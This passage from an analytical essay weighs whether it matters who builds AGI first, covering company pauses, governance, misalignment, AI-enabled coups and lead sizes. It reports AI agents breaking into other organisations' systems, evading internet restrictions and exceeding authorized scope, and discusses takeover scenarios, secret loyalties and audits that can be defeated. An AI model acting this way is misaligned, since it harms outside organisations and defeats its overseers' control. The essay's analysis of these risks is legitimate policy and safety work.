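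OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily paused some of their work six months after Transformer published *The end of voluntary pauses*, its article about the new policy. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organizations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

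OpenAI went further in September, after another agent evaded restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

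These decisions required real sacrifices, which is evidence against the cynical view that no company will ever slow down while competitors are close. They are weaker evidence that it matters which company leads. OpenAI, which Musk accuses of abandoning its mission, gave up a flagship release, while Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after describing its own pause, although OpenAI's incidents may have been worse. Meta, which has never presented itself as the careful developer, also delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

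The companies also stopped only after something had gone wrong, and most of the pauses lasted weeks. Nobody outside the companies could make them pause for longer. A company on the verge of AGI might have to stop for a year because of a danger that had not yet harmed anyone, even as a competitor overtook it, and no developer has done anything like that.

### Who can overrule the chief executive

A careful company may not stay careful if its leader changes his mind about safety or was never as careful as he seemed. Altman testified that OpenAI's co-founders felt no single person should control AGI, as KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports. AGI developers differ greatly in who could stop their leader.

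In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to fire him, but it needed the staff and the main investor to accept its decision.

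In sworn testimony at the trial about what led to the dismissal, Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman for the directors, according to Geo.tv's *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports Murati's testimony that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. This was incorrect, and she did not believe he was telling the truth. Altman denied being dishonest, and both witnesses now run companies that compete with his. Still, if Murati is right, OpenAI's chief executive could bypass one of its safety procedures by giving a false assurance.

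The court dismissed Musk's claims against OpenAI without deciding whether the company had betrayed its charitable mission. In May an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, as SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has controlled the company since a restructuring in 2025 and can appoint and remove its directors. However, nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time. The foundation's stake was then worth $130 billion, so it would also lose a lot of money by holding the company back.

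The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors, who could dismiss Amodei. This separates oversight from profit better than OpenAI's arrangement does, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent. The critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum expresses doubt that Anthropic's governance would survive real pressure. The trust hasn't faced a public test like the one OpenAI's board faced in 2023, and Anthropic's planned stock-market listing would add investors who expect growth.

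Google DeepMind has no independent body of this kind. Hassabis answers to Google's management, which can overrule him. DeepMind spent years seeking a legal structure that would give it more autonomy, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Page, whose attitude to safety alarmed Musk in 2015, and his co-founder Sergey Brin still hold about half the votes in Google's parent company. Page therefore remains one of the few people who could decide what Google does with AGI.

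Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so neither the board nor the other shareholders can remove him. Musk has comparable power over xAI because it has merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, and he controls most of SpaceX's votes. Altman cited SpaceX in court as an example of how successful founders make their control permanent. Brockman and Sutskever refused to give Musk this kind of power over OpenAI in 2017.

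## The case that a misaligned AGI would leave no winner

Trustees and directors may be able to restrain the head of an AI company, but that helps little if the company can't control its AI. The cases for a democratic winner and for a careful one both assume that the winner can control what it builds. If nobody can control the first superintelligence, it will do much the same to the world whether Americans or Chinese built it, however good their intentions were.

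Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest".

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how developers make AI. Developers don't write goals into a modern system. They adjust an enormous collection of numbers until the system does well in training, and they can't tell why it makes a given choice, according to *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Training rewards a system for what it does, whatever its reasons, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour. The system may behave quite differently in new circumstances. An American company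 and a Chinese one might therefore build systems with different goals, but the difference would have nothing to do with democracy.

The argument also requires that unintended goals would be fatal. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and very hard to achieve once you have been switched off. A superintelligence would therefore try to take the resources that people need and stop them from interfering, even if it had nothing against them. It would probably succeed, because it would be far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking. MIRI therefore calls superintelligence "a global suicide bomb" and not a national weapon.

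Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a careful AI developer would do better than a careless one, because they think no developer knows what to be careful about. They draw a comparison with Chernobyl, where the operators neglected the safety manuals of a reactor that physicists understood well. It matters a great deal who builds and runs a nuclear reactor: the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody. But AI developers have no safety manuals to follow, because nobody understands their systems well enough to write them. Yudkowsky and Soares also think developers can't learn by trial and error, because nobody would survive the first serious mistake with a superintelligence.

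### Tegmark's reply to Amodei

In October 2024 Amodei proposed an early version of his coalition of democracies, which would use AI to achieve military superiority. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who also works on AI safety, replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He wrote that the race to AGI is a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line, unlike an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser.

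Tegmark's reason was that developers were closer to building AGI than to controlling it. Most alignment work had trained models not to say bad things rather than not to want them, which he compared to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory and other software, and thought research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He argued that a company with a working plan would have no good reason to hide it, because if it lost the race, it would much prefer that the winner be able to control its own AGI.

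Tegmark also thought winning the race would be worth less than Amodei supposed. He wanted countries to develop "tool AI", which he defined as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals, and to forbid AGI until someone could show that it was controllable. He believed this would enrich America and China by much more than either could gain by dominating the planet. If so, the winner's identity would matter less even without a danger of misalignment, because most of the benefits of AI wouldn't depend on winning. But because he defined tool AI as controllable, it's unclear how many of the most useful systems would qualify.

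If Tegmark is right, no well-informed government would want to race. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and write in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* that any country that understood the threat would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it. Governments that race anyway either haven't thought about the danger or don't believe that losing control is close to certain.

### Near certainty and serious risk

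In the strong form of the argument, control is nearly impossible, so it doesn't matter who wins. In the weak form, the chance of losing control is large enough that the winner's identity matters less than it otherwise would. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the strong form. Tegmark comes close, since he considered it highly unlikely that anyone would find a way to control AGI in time.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, defend the weak form. They warn that an American race for superintelligence could end in defeat, war with China, or humanity losing control of AI, but they say that none of the AI takeover scenarios "is a foregone conclusion". They also cite the July attack on Hugging Face as evidence that AIs already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The similar break-ins by Anthropic's models fit the argument that a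 builder's good intentions don't carry over to its AI. But both companies regained control, so these incidents are better evidence for the weak form than for the strong one.

The winner's identity makes no difference only under the strong form of the argument, and only if losing control is certain. If every builder had a 90 per cent chance of losing control, the winner's identity would matter a tenth as much as if control were assured, which could still be a lot. Even MIRI's research leadership, which puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively, is not certain. But at such odds, it would make little sense to spend much effort on choosing the winner, because persuading everyone not to build superintelligence would do far more good.

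Defenders of the book sometimes argue from a much lower risk of ruin than the book does. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers the philosopher William MacAskill, a critic of the book. In the exchange, his opponent suggests that nobody can be more than 90 per cent confident that a race to superintelligence would turn out well, which leaves at least a 10 per cent chance of ruin. MacAskill objects that the book doesn't argue for a 10 per cent chance. A 10 per cent risk is an excellent reason to slow down, since few people would board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. But it reduces the importance of who wins by only a tenth, so it doesn't show that the winner is irrelevant.

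A Lawfare review of the book identifies three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last bears most directly on who should win. Weaker systems might provide warnings or help with safety research, and some builders might make better use of these than others. MIRI expects little from either, because it thinks plans to use weaker AI to help align superintelligence are unsound.

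Another critical post, *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, claims that someone could build superintelligence without killing everyone, though not in the way humanity is likely to build it by default. One reply called this pedantic, since nobody would deny that a nuclear war would kill a billion people just because the great powers could fire all their missiles into the ocean. That is a fair defence of the book's title, but if a safe route exists and is slow or expensive, it matters a great deal whether the first builder is willing to take it.

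### What supporters of a democratic lead expect

Amodei put the chance that the future of AI would go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists other estimates. Musk has said around 20 per cent, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, between 10 and 20. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent.

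These people estimated different things. Some mean extinction by "doom", and others include the collapse of civilization. Amodei's figure is for a future that goes really badly, which could include one where a dictator has perfect control of his AI, so it isn't an estimate of loss of control alone. More importantly, a single number for the whole world averages over all the possible winners. Judging how much the winner matters requires knowing how likely each one would be to lose control of its AI.

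If every developer had a 25 per cent chance of losing control of AGI, who built it first would still matter three quarters as much as it would without that risk. Amodei's own estimate is therefore consistent with wanting a democracy to win, though it makes it strange to speak of winning as if it ended the danger.

In January 2026 Amodei called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". It might fulfil itself because a builder who thought care was useless would have no reason to take any. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't quite believe this, since they think stopping is possible and might not even be very hard.

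By September Amodei preferred not to give a single probability. In a CNN interview quoted in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he said the risk is very low on the right path but could be higher than his earlier numbers on the wrong one. He added that if the industry goes too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology" and the chance of things going wrong will be very high. Amodei therefore sees the danger of catastrophe as a reason to care who builds AGI first.

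### Builders who keep control and builders who lose it

If alignment is difficult but possible, some builders may be more likely to achieve it than others. If a careful builder had a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its AGI and a careless one had a 30 per cent chance, humanity would be 20 percentage points more likely to keep control of its future with the careful one building first. That could easily outweigh any difference in how the two would use an obedient AI. Builders with identical political values could still differ in this way, and a democracy could be more dangerous than an autocracy.

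So the possibility of misalignment can make it matter more who wins, but only if control is neither easy nor hopeless. Anthropic has bet on this same intermediate case. Nobody knows how hard control will be, and whether actual developers differ much in how careful they are is a separate empirical question.

A builder's circumstances could also affect how safe it is. If a longer lead leaves more room for safety, as Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay, a mediocre company with a two-year lead might be safer than an excellent one with a two-week lead, provided it used the time for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed the US government would make safety an important goal, whereas they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned.

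Willingness to stop may matter most of all, even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it doesn't matter who builds superintelligence. Somebody will probably build AGI first, and will then have to decide whether to go on to superintelligence. A first builder that stopped would at least gain time. MIRI says that restrictions in one country and a few close allies wouldn't be enough, because others would carry on. But a government whose companies were ahead, and whose allies made most of the world's advanced chips, would be much better placed to obtain a worldwide ban than one that was behind. Someone who accepts the strong form could therefore care a great deal about who is leading now, and hope that the leader is alarmed.

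But even if a careful builder makes the first superintelligence and keeps control of it, a careless one may lose control of the second. Rendall and colleagues note that a single reckless developer might cause the catastrophe that all the others had avoided, and that an aligned AI might not stay aligned if it had to compete with powerful misaligned ones. Coming first would protect people only if the winner could stop everyone else from building an uncontrolled system, or defend the world against one. Stopping everyone else would require near-dominance, which many people who favor only a lead say they don't want.

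### The price of racing for the better winner

If one builder were shown to be safer than another, its supporters would want to help it win, most obviously by speeding it up. Rendall and colleagues argue that this increases the danger for everyone. Building AGI is quicker and easier without safety work, so a race favours builders who skip it. Even conscientious builders would have less time for alignment and would move money and researchers away from it. Both sides would become more secretive, and governments would demand AI that was good at gaining power over rivals, which is a bad ability to give a system that might have the wrong goals.

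Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Schmidt's commission and Wang's company, Scale AI, had both pressed for more Pentagon spending on AI, so this worry is not limited to opponents of military AI.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would confer a decisive military advantage, the race creates a security dilemma and makes loss of control more dangerous, since an AI that could disarm a nuclear power would be very hard for its own government to restrain. Someone who expects superintelligence to be weaker can worry less about losing control of it, but also has less reason to race.

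One can accept this argument and still believe that it matters enormously who wins. Nobody should race if the race would do more harm than the better winner would prevent. For example, a careful builder might have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its AGI, and a careless one a 30 per cent chance. If the careful builder hurries so much that its own chance rises to 30 per cent, it is no safer than the careless one.

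Some ways of helping the better builder may be less dangerous. Amodei prefers to slow China down by withholding chips, which might ease the pressure on American companies. But Rendall and colleagues fear that treating China as a competitor for superintelligence could provoke it into becoming one. If safety costs as little as Astral Codex Ten argues, a careful builder could stay ahead without neglecting it.

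An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, claims that it is rational for both governments to ignore the danger, since the whole world shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize. This is a mistake, because a president who shares a fatal risk with everyone else would still die if it materialized. Ignoring the risk would make sense only if his restraint did little to reduce it, or if he thought defeat was about as bad as extinction. To believe the latter, he would need to be very sure of how bad the other side's victory would be.

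Amodei's remarks to CNN suggest that he sees danger both in going too fast and in leaving the lead to the wrong people. But he didn't say what he fears those people would do. If he meant that they would use an obedient AI to oppress people, his fear is about their values, and he has to weigh it against the added risk that a faster race leaves nobody in control. If he meant that they would lose control of the AI, he needs evidence that they would be more likely to lose it than American companies that are rushing.

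If the most careful developers published their best alignment methods, less careful ones would become safer too, and it would matter less which of them built AGI first. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. They write that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But fitting a warhead with one of these devices causes little delay. If alignment took an extra year of work, a careless developer could know how to do it and still decide not to wait.

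## The case that concentrated power is dangerous whoever holds it

Even if a builder waits until its AI is safe, and the AI then obeys every order, someone still has to give the orders. Some researchers think it matters less which country that person lives in than whether anyone else can overrule them. A president, a party leader or a chief executive could become the only person the AI obeys. On this view, what matters most is whether control of AGI is narrow or shared, and it could become too narrow in any country.

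Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. They have in mind AI more capable than AGI needs to be, which could outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and control robots good enough to replace soldiers. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. But they don't think a coup has to begin with a plot, and in the scenarios they find most plausible, the person who eventually takes over seeks much less at first.

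### How AI could make a coup easier

AI systems that obey one leader could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup now requires. "AI-Enabled Coups" calls this obedience singular loyalty. In one of the paper's examples, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The president insists that the robots obey him, since he is commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first. The robots will therefore carry out some illegal orders. Even conscientious developers would find this hard to avoid, because officials disagree about what the law requires in a constitutional crisis, and a leader could also give the robots a false account of events.

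A secret loyalty is harder to guard against because the AI appears to serve its owner while working for someone else. A chief executive who has replaced his researchers with AI systems that answer to him could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could do the same to its successors, and the army could eventually buy AI that is loyal to him. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, but this takes a lot of human work and the deception is easy to discover. Automated research would remove the human witnesses, though detection may improve too. In one experiment, auditors who could see a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. A company could therefore defeat an audit by limiting what the auditors see.

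The last risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. For example, a president who alone can use the best hacking AI might take over his own army's robots. Access could narrow because rising costs drive companies out, because a government merges them, or because one of them pulls ahead after automating its research. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, in the four months after AI research is fully automated, better software alone would produce as much progress as now takes three years. About three years separated GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, from ChatGPT. A company that spent four months testing a model before releasing it might then be that far ahead of everyone outside. Within the company, few employees would need the best models once AI did the research, and the chief executive could demand a version without safeguards or monitoring.

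Exclusive access can result from sensible precautions. Anthropic had good reason to give Mythos Preview only to selected partners. If companies and governments treat much stronger systems the same way, a few people may have capabilities that nobody else can match or even assess.

### Presidents, executives and suppliers

A head of state is in the best position to stage a coup, because many of the steps would be legal. Governments rarely use some of their powers because they lack the staff. With cheap AI, a president could investigate every opponent for every minor offence, and replace the officials who run elections with software he controls. In one scenario, a president has sole access to AI with superhuman political skill. His party wins by landslides, he blames a foreign power for a cyberattack he ordered, and he uses the emergency to dissolve the legislature. If he preferred force, he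 might not need the whole army. Sixty soldiers were able to overthrow the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten to carry out a coup in Ghana in 1981, because other forces did not intervene.

A company's leaders have no authority over an army, so to seize power they would need AI systems secretly loyal to them or an army of their own. The paper describes a company that replaces its employees with AI, builds a huge industry of factories and robots, and has its robots make thousands of tiny armed drones when the government tries to break it up. This seems the least likely route, since a government would notice such an industry while it still had the stronger army. The paper's response is that antitrust cases often take years, which might be too long if AI progress is very fast.

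The leading AI company could take over without making any weapons itself. Defence contractors may all have to use its AI to stay competitive, so a hidden loyalty or a flaw in that AI could reach every drone they design. Buying from five contractors would not protect an army if all five used the same AI for design work. Officers could also exploit the army's dependence on AI. A few of them might hack the AI that advises the army so that it tells everyone the coup already has broad support. Coups often succeed because potential opponents believe that resistance is hopeless.

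Beating China would do little to help a chief executive, who needs a lead over other American companies, since those companies could all be ahead of China and still level with one another. A president would gain more, because he could demand access to every company's best models on grounds of national security. The race itself would help both the president and the supplier, because armies that fear falling behind will automate sooner and check their systems less carefully. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make war over Taiwan more likely, and even the threat of war could push armies to deploy robots hastily. But losing the race would cause at least as much panic as winning it.

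Winning the race to AGI would more clearly affect how far a coup could reach. An American dictator would rule only America if China were level with it, but if America had a decisive strategic advantage, he could rule everyone, perhaps indefinitely. *AGI and World Government*, a note from Forethought, which also published the work on coups, raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. In that case, Brazilians and Indians would have as much reason as Americans to care who could overrule the project's director.

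### One national project or several

Katzke and Futerman use similar reasoning against an American race to superintelligence. They argue that if superintelligence could defeat any foreign army, the few people who controlled it would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese or Russian dominance if America kept its democratic character. But they think a successful project would probably destroy that character, especially if racing meant working fast, in secret and without public input.

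Superintelligence endangers democracy to the extent that a few people can use it without anyone else's cooperation. Military superiority abroad doesn't always create this danger at home. No general used America's early monopoly on atomic bombs to overthrow Congress, and one who tried would still have needed soldiers willing to arrest its members. A law could require several institutions to approve any use of superintelligence, as Katzke and Futerman would want, but they doubt that any limits could restrain so much power.

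In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme to build AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. Supporters of a single project can argue that it would be easier to oversee than several companies. Congress would have one set of managers to question and one programme to halt. American developers would no longer race each other, and there would be fewer chances for somebody to build a misaligned system. Elected officials could also dismiss the project's director, whereas nobody can dismiss Mark Zuckerberg from Meta.

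The most detailed comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It finds that merging the projects would probably reduce racing among Western companies, but regulation might do the same, and competitors have an incentive to expose each other's mistakes. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling America's chips would speed up American development, but China might respond by centralising too, blockading Taiwan or trying harder to steal the models. The effect on security is also unclear, because a single project would be better defended but would attract more serious attacks.

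The effect on power is easier to predict. No other Western developer would have the expertise to expose the project's misconduct, and none would sell comparable AI to everyone else. The project would also be closer to the president. A law could require the project to let private companies sell access to its models, but a government could repeal that law, whereas a company with competitors has to sell to survive. The authors conclude, with great uncertainty, that centralising would probably do more harm than good. They ask what would stop a single project from ignoring its checks once it was powerful enough.

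This conclusion rests partly on their belief that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is below 10 per cent. Someone who put it at 50 per cent might accept much more concentration of power in exchange for fewer and slower projects. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided warning against a single project, concedes that high safety standards may be harder to maintain with many developers.

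Having several projects doesn't guarantee that control is shared. If five companies each obey their founder and the president can use all their models, power could end up in fewer hands than if a single project answered to Congress, the courts and allied governments. Forethought suggests that a national project could be limited to training the basic models and testing them for safety, while private companies adapt and sell them. In its view, whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects.

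### A human dictator or a misaligned AI

If having a single project made AI easier to control but also made it easier for a person to seize power, whether to accept that tradeoff would depend on whether an AI takeover or a human takeover would be worse. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) tentatively leans towards the view that a human takeover would be worse.

Davidson argues that today's models are more patient, honest and unselfish than people. Developers reward them for behaving well, whereas evolution rewarded humans for selfishness whenever they could get away with it. But a fair comparison is between an AI that has seized power and a person who has. If an AI has seized power, something must have gone badly wrong in its training, and because nobody knows what future systems will want, its goals might be far worse than an average AI's. Davidson accepts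 this but thinks people can overstate it, because a takeover would mainly show that the developers had failed to make the AI accept human control. They might still have given it fairly good aims.

A person who seizes power isn't typical. Davidson expects such a person to be self-obsessed, and a human dictator might torment people out of sadism or revenge, which seems less likely in an AI. An AI able to take over the world would also be too intelligent to make certain disastrous mistakes, though a human dictator could avoid them by listening to AI advisers. In the dictator's favour, most people value recognisable things such as friendship and pleasure, and a ruler with unlimited wealth and no rivals would have less reason to be cruel.

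Davidson doubts his conclusion mainly because of how developers might train future systems. If they mostly reward AI for finishing automated tasks, such as writing software, it may develop a drive to make progress and use resources well, but little kindness. Such an AI might fill the future with efficient activity that is worth almost nothing to anyone.

On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled discussing the question with others and concluding that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject Davidson's starting point, because they think good behaviour in training reveals little about a system's goals. Davidson also wrote more than a year before OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, which makes the claim that such models are nicer than people less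 convincing. Much of his comparison is about what the victor would do with the long future, but most people alive today would surely prefer a dictator who let them live to an AI that killed them.

The two disasters could also happen together. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power, because he would have to trust the AI to seize power on his behalf and couldn't easily use people to control it. Davidson and colleagues also think a coup could succeed temporarily, until the AI systems that carried it out turned against its leader. A national project that made coups more likely would therefore lose some of its safety advantage.

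### Starting from a democracy

Even someone who cares only about keeping power out of a few hands has a reason to want a democracy to build AGI first. A would-be dictator in America has to get past courts, a legislature, rival companies and an opposition party that expects to govern again, while in China a small group already controls the army, the courts and the press. Coups have been rare in mature democracies, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge, and are more common in countries that combine elements of democracy and autocracy. Soldiers in mature democracies are loyal to their institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

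Suppose an American AGI had a 20 per cent chance of ending up under the control of a few people, and a Chinese one had a 90 per cent chance. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones were similar, the fear of concentrated power would be a strong argument for an American victory. If America won through a secret national project that raised its own risk to 60 per cent, an American victory would still be better than a Chinese one, but the difference in risk would fall from 70 percentage points to 30.

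The historical record probably makes democracies look safer than they would be with AGI. Coups have failed, or never been attempted, partly because soldiers might refuse orders, and that protection could disappear if robots replaced them. Elected leaders in Venezuela, Hungary and Poland weakened the checks on their power without AI. Revenue from AI could also make governments less accountable, as oil revenue often does. So how much safer it would be for a democracy to build AGI first depends on whether courts and legislatures could still restrain a president once machines enforced his orders.

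Some policies would help a democracy win and also keep power dispersed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. Withholding chips from China, as Amodei wants, would increase America's lead without requiring a single American project. Allies could also share decisions about a project, as America, Britain and Canada did for nuclear weapons through a joint committee under the Quebec Agreement of 1943. The two aims conflict most when a government believes it can win only by putting all its chips and researchers under one secret command.

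### Protections against any winner

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups or create secret loyalties. Developers should publish these rules and write them into their contracts with governments, so that a president can't change them alone. In the armed forces, no single person should control enough AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers or need approval from several senior officials. Armies should use AI from several independent developers to design their weapons, so that one hidden loyalty can't spread through all the weapons.

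Under one proposal to guard against secret loyalties in AI models, independent auditors would examine the training data and code as well as the finished model. Different teams would handle different stages of training, so that no one team could easily insert a loyalty. Developers would also record a digital fingerprint of each model when training ends, to reveal later tampering. They would design their security to stop their own chief executive as well as foreign spies.

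The paper's remedy for exclusive access depends on how dangerous the capability is. It recommends wide access to AI that gives strategic advice, including for opposition parties. AI that is good at hacking should go first to the people who protect important systems, under close supervision. Military AI is too dangerous to share widely, so several government bodies should oversee it. Legislators from all major parties should know what a company's best internal models can do, even if the public can't.

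The authors admit that a determined leader could remove many of these protections, but they think many potential plotters are opportunists who would attempt a coup only if it looked easy. Other protections would be hard for one person to remove, because a company, a court or a legislature would have to agree. The authors also hope that leaders will support the rules now, while none of them knows who could seize power later.

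Davidson and colleagues designed these measures for democracies, though they think many of the principles apply elsewhere. Almost any government would have reason to impose them on a private company, to keep its chief executive from having his own army. But a ruler whom no court can overrule could ignore them whenever he chose. His colleagues in a ruling party have good reason to want such rules, because AI loyal to him would let him rule without their support. They would have to insist on the rules before he had that AI, while he still needed their support.

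## How long the first builder's lead would last

A dictator could use AGI to dominate other countries, or a democracy could use it to restrain a dictator, only while their rivals had nothing comparable. If rivals catch up within months and the first builder hasn't dominated them by then, it matters little who built AGI first. Rivals soon copied the steam engine and the atomic bomb, so people who expect a lasting lead have to explain why AGI would be different.

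### How a small lead could grow

Skilled researchers are scarce, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the amount of cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times faster. Each year, developers train their largest models with about 4.5 times as much computing power as the year before. Better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year, and improvements made after training may add another factor of three. Together, these gains are equivalent to multiplying computing power more than thirtyfold every year.

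Once AI could do everything a human AI researcher does, the first builder's research workforce could expand at roughly that rate, while its rivals still relied mostly on people. A gap that customers had barely noticed could therefore grow within months into the equivalent of several years. The leader could then put its AI to work on weapons or on the economy.

Good ideas may become harder to find as fast as the researchers improve, in which case progress won't accelerate for long. Even a large lead in software may not be enough to win a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that people who want to race seem to imagine a threshold above which an AI beats anything weaker, including a system just below it. But the outcome may depend on the size of the gap. An AI at level 30 might dominate a country whose best AI was at level 15, but not one whose best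 AI was at level 29. If so, reaching AGI first would achieve little unless the first builder also got far ahead.

### What six months would be worth

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a six-month lead equals about 7 points, slightly less than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

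If automated research made progress ten times faster, six months would bring 70 points, more than twice the advance of about 32 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. That speed is close to Davidson's scenario of three years' progress in four months.

How much a lead is worth depends on whether the rival speeds up too. In each row below, the rival starts six months (7 points) behind, and then six months pass.

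| Speed of progress | Leader gains | Rival gains | Gap afterwards | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's new level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 7 points | 7 points | 7 points | 6 months |
| Leader ten times faster, rival normal | 70 points | 7 points | 70 points | 6 months if it now speeds up tenfold, 5 years if it doesn't |
| Both ten times faster | 70 points | 70 points | 7 points | 18 days |

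The middle row shows how a lead could last. After six months the rival reaches the level at which the leader's progress sped up. The rival may then speed up too, which would stop the gap from growing, but by then the gap is ten times its original size. In the bottom row the rival speeds up at the same time as the leader, perhaps because the leader sells its AI researchers to any buyer or because a spy has stolen them. Faster progress then shrinks a six-month lead to less than three weeks. So acceleration helps the leader only if the leader can keep its cause from the rival.

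These figures come from extending a straight line far beyond anything Epoch has measured, and 70 points on a set of benchmarks might not give much military advantage. Progress would also be uneven across fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that mathematics and computer science will speed up more than drug development, which has to wait for experiments.

Governments would not speed up much either. The same paper describes an imagined century after 1925 in which everything happens ten times faster. In that version, the United States drops the first atomic bomb on Japan about three months after the Manhattan Project starts, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev over Cuba. At that speed, America's atomic monopoly, which lasted four years, would have ended in about five months. A country with a six-month lead might therefore have technology five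 years ahead of its rival's, but its leaders would have had only six months to agree on what to do with it.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leader in AI could come to dominate by growing faster than other countries, without attacking anyone or breaking international rules.

When two economies grow at the same steady percentage, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. AGI and capable robots could change this, because a country could spend its output on more workers, in the form of chips and machines, and those workers would produce more output. The growth rate would then rise with the size of the economy. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

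Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

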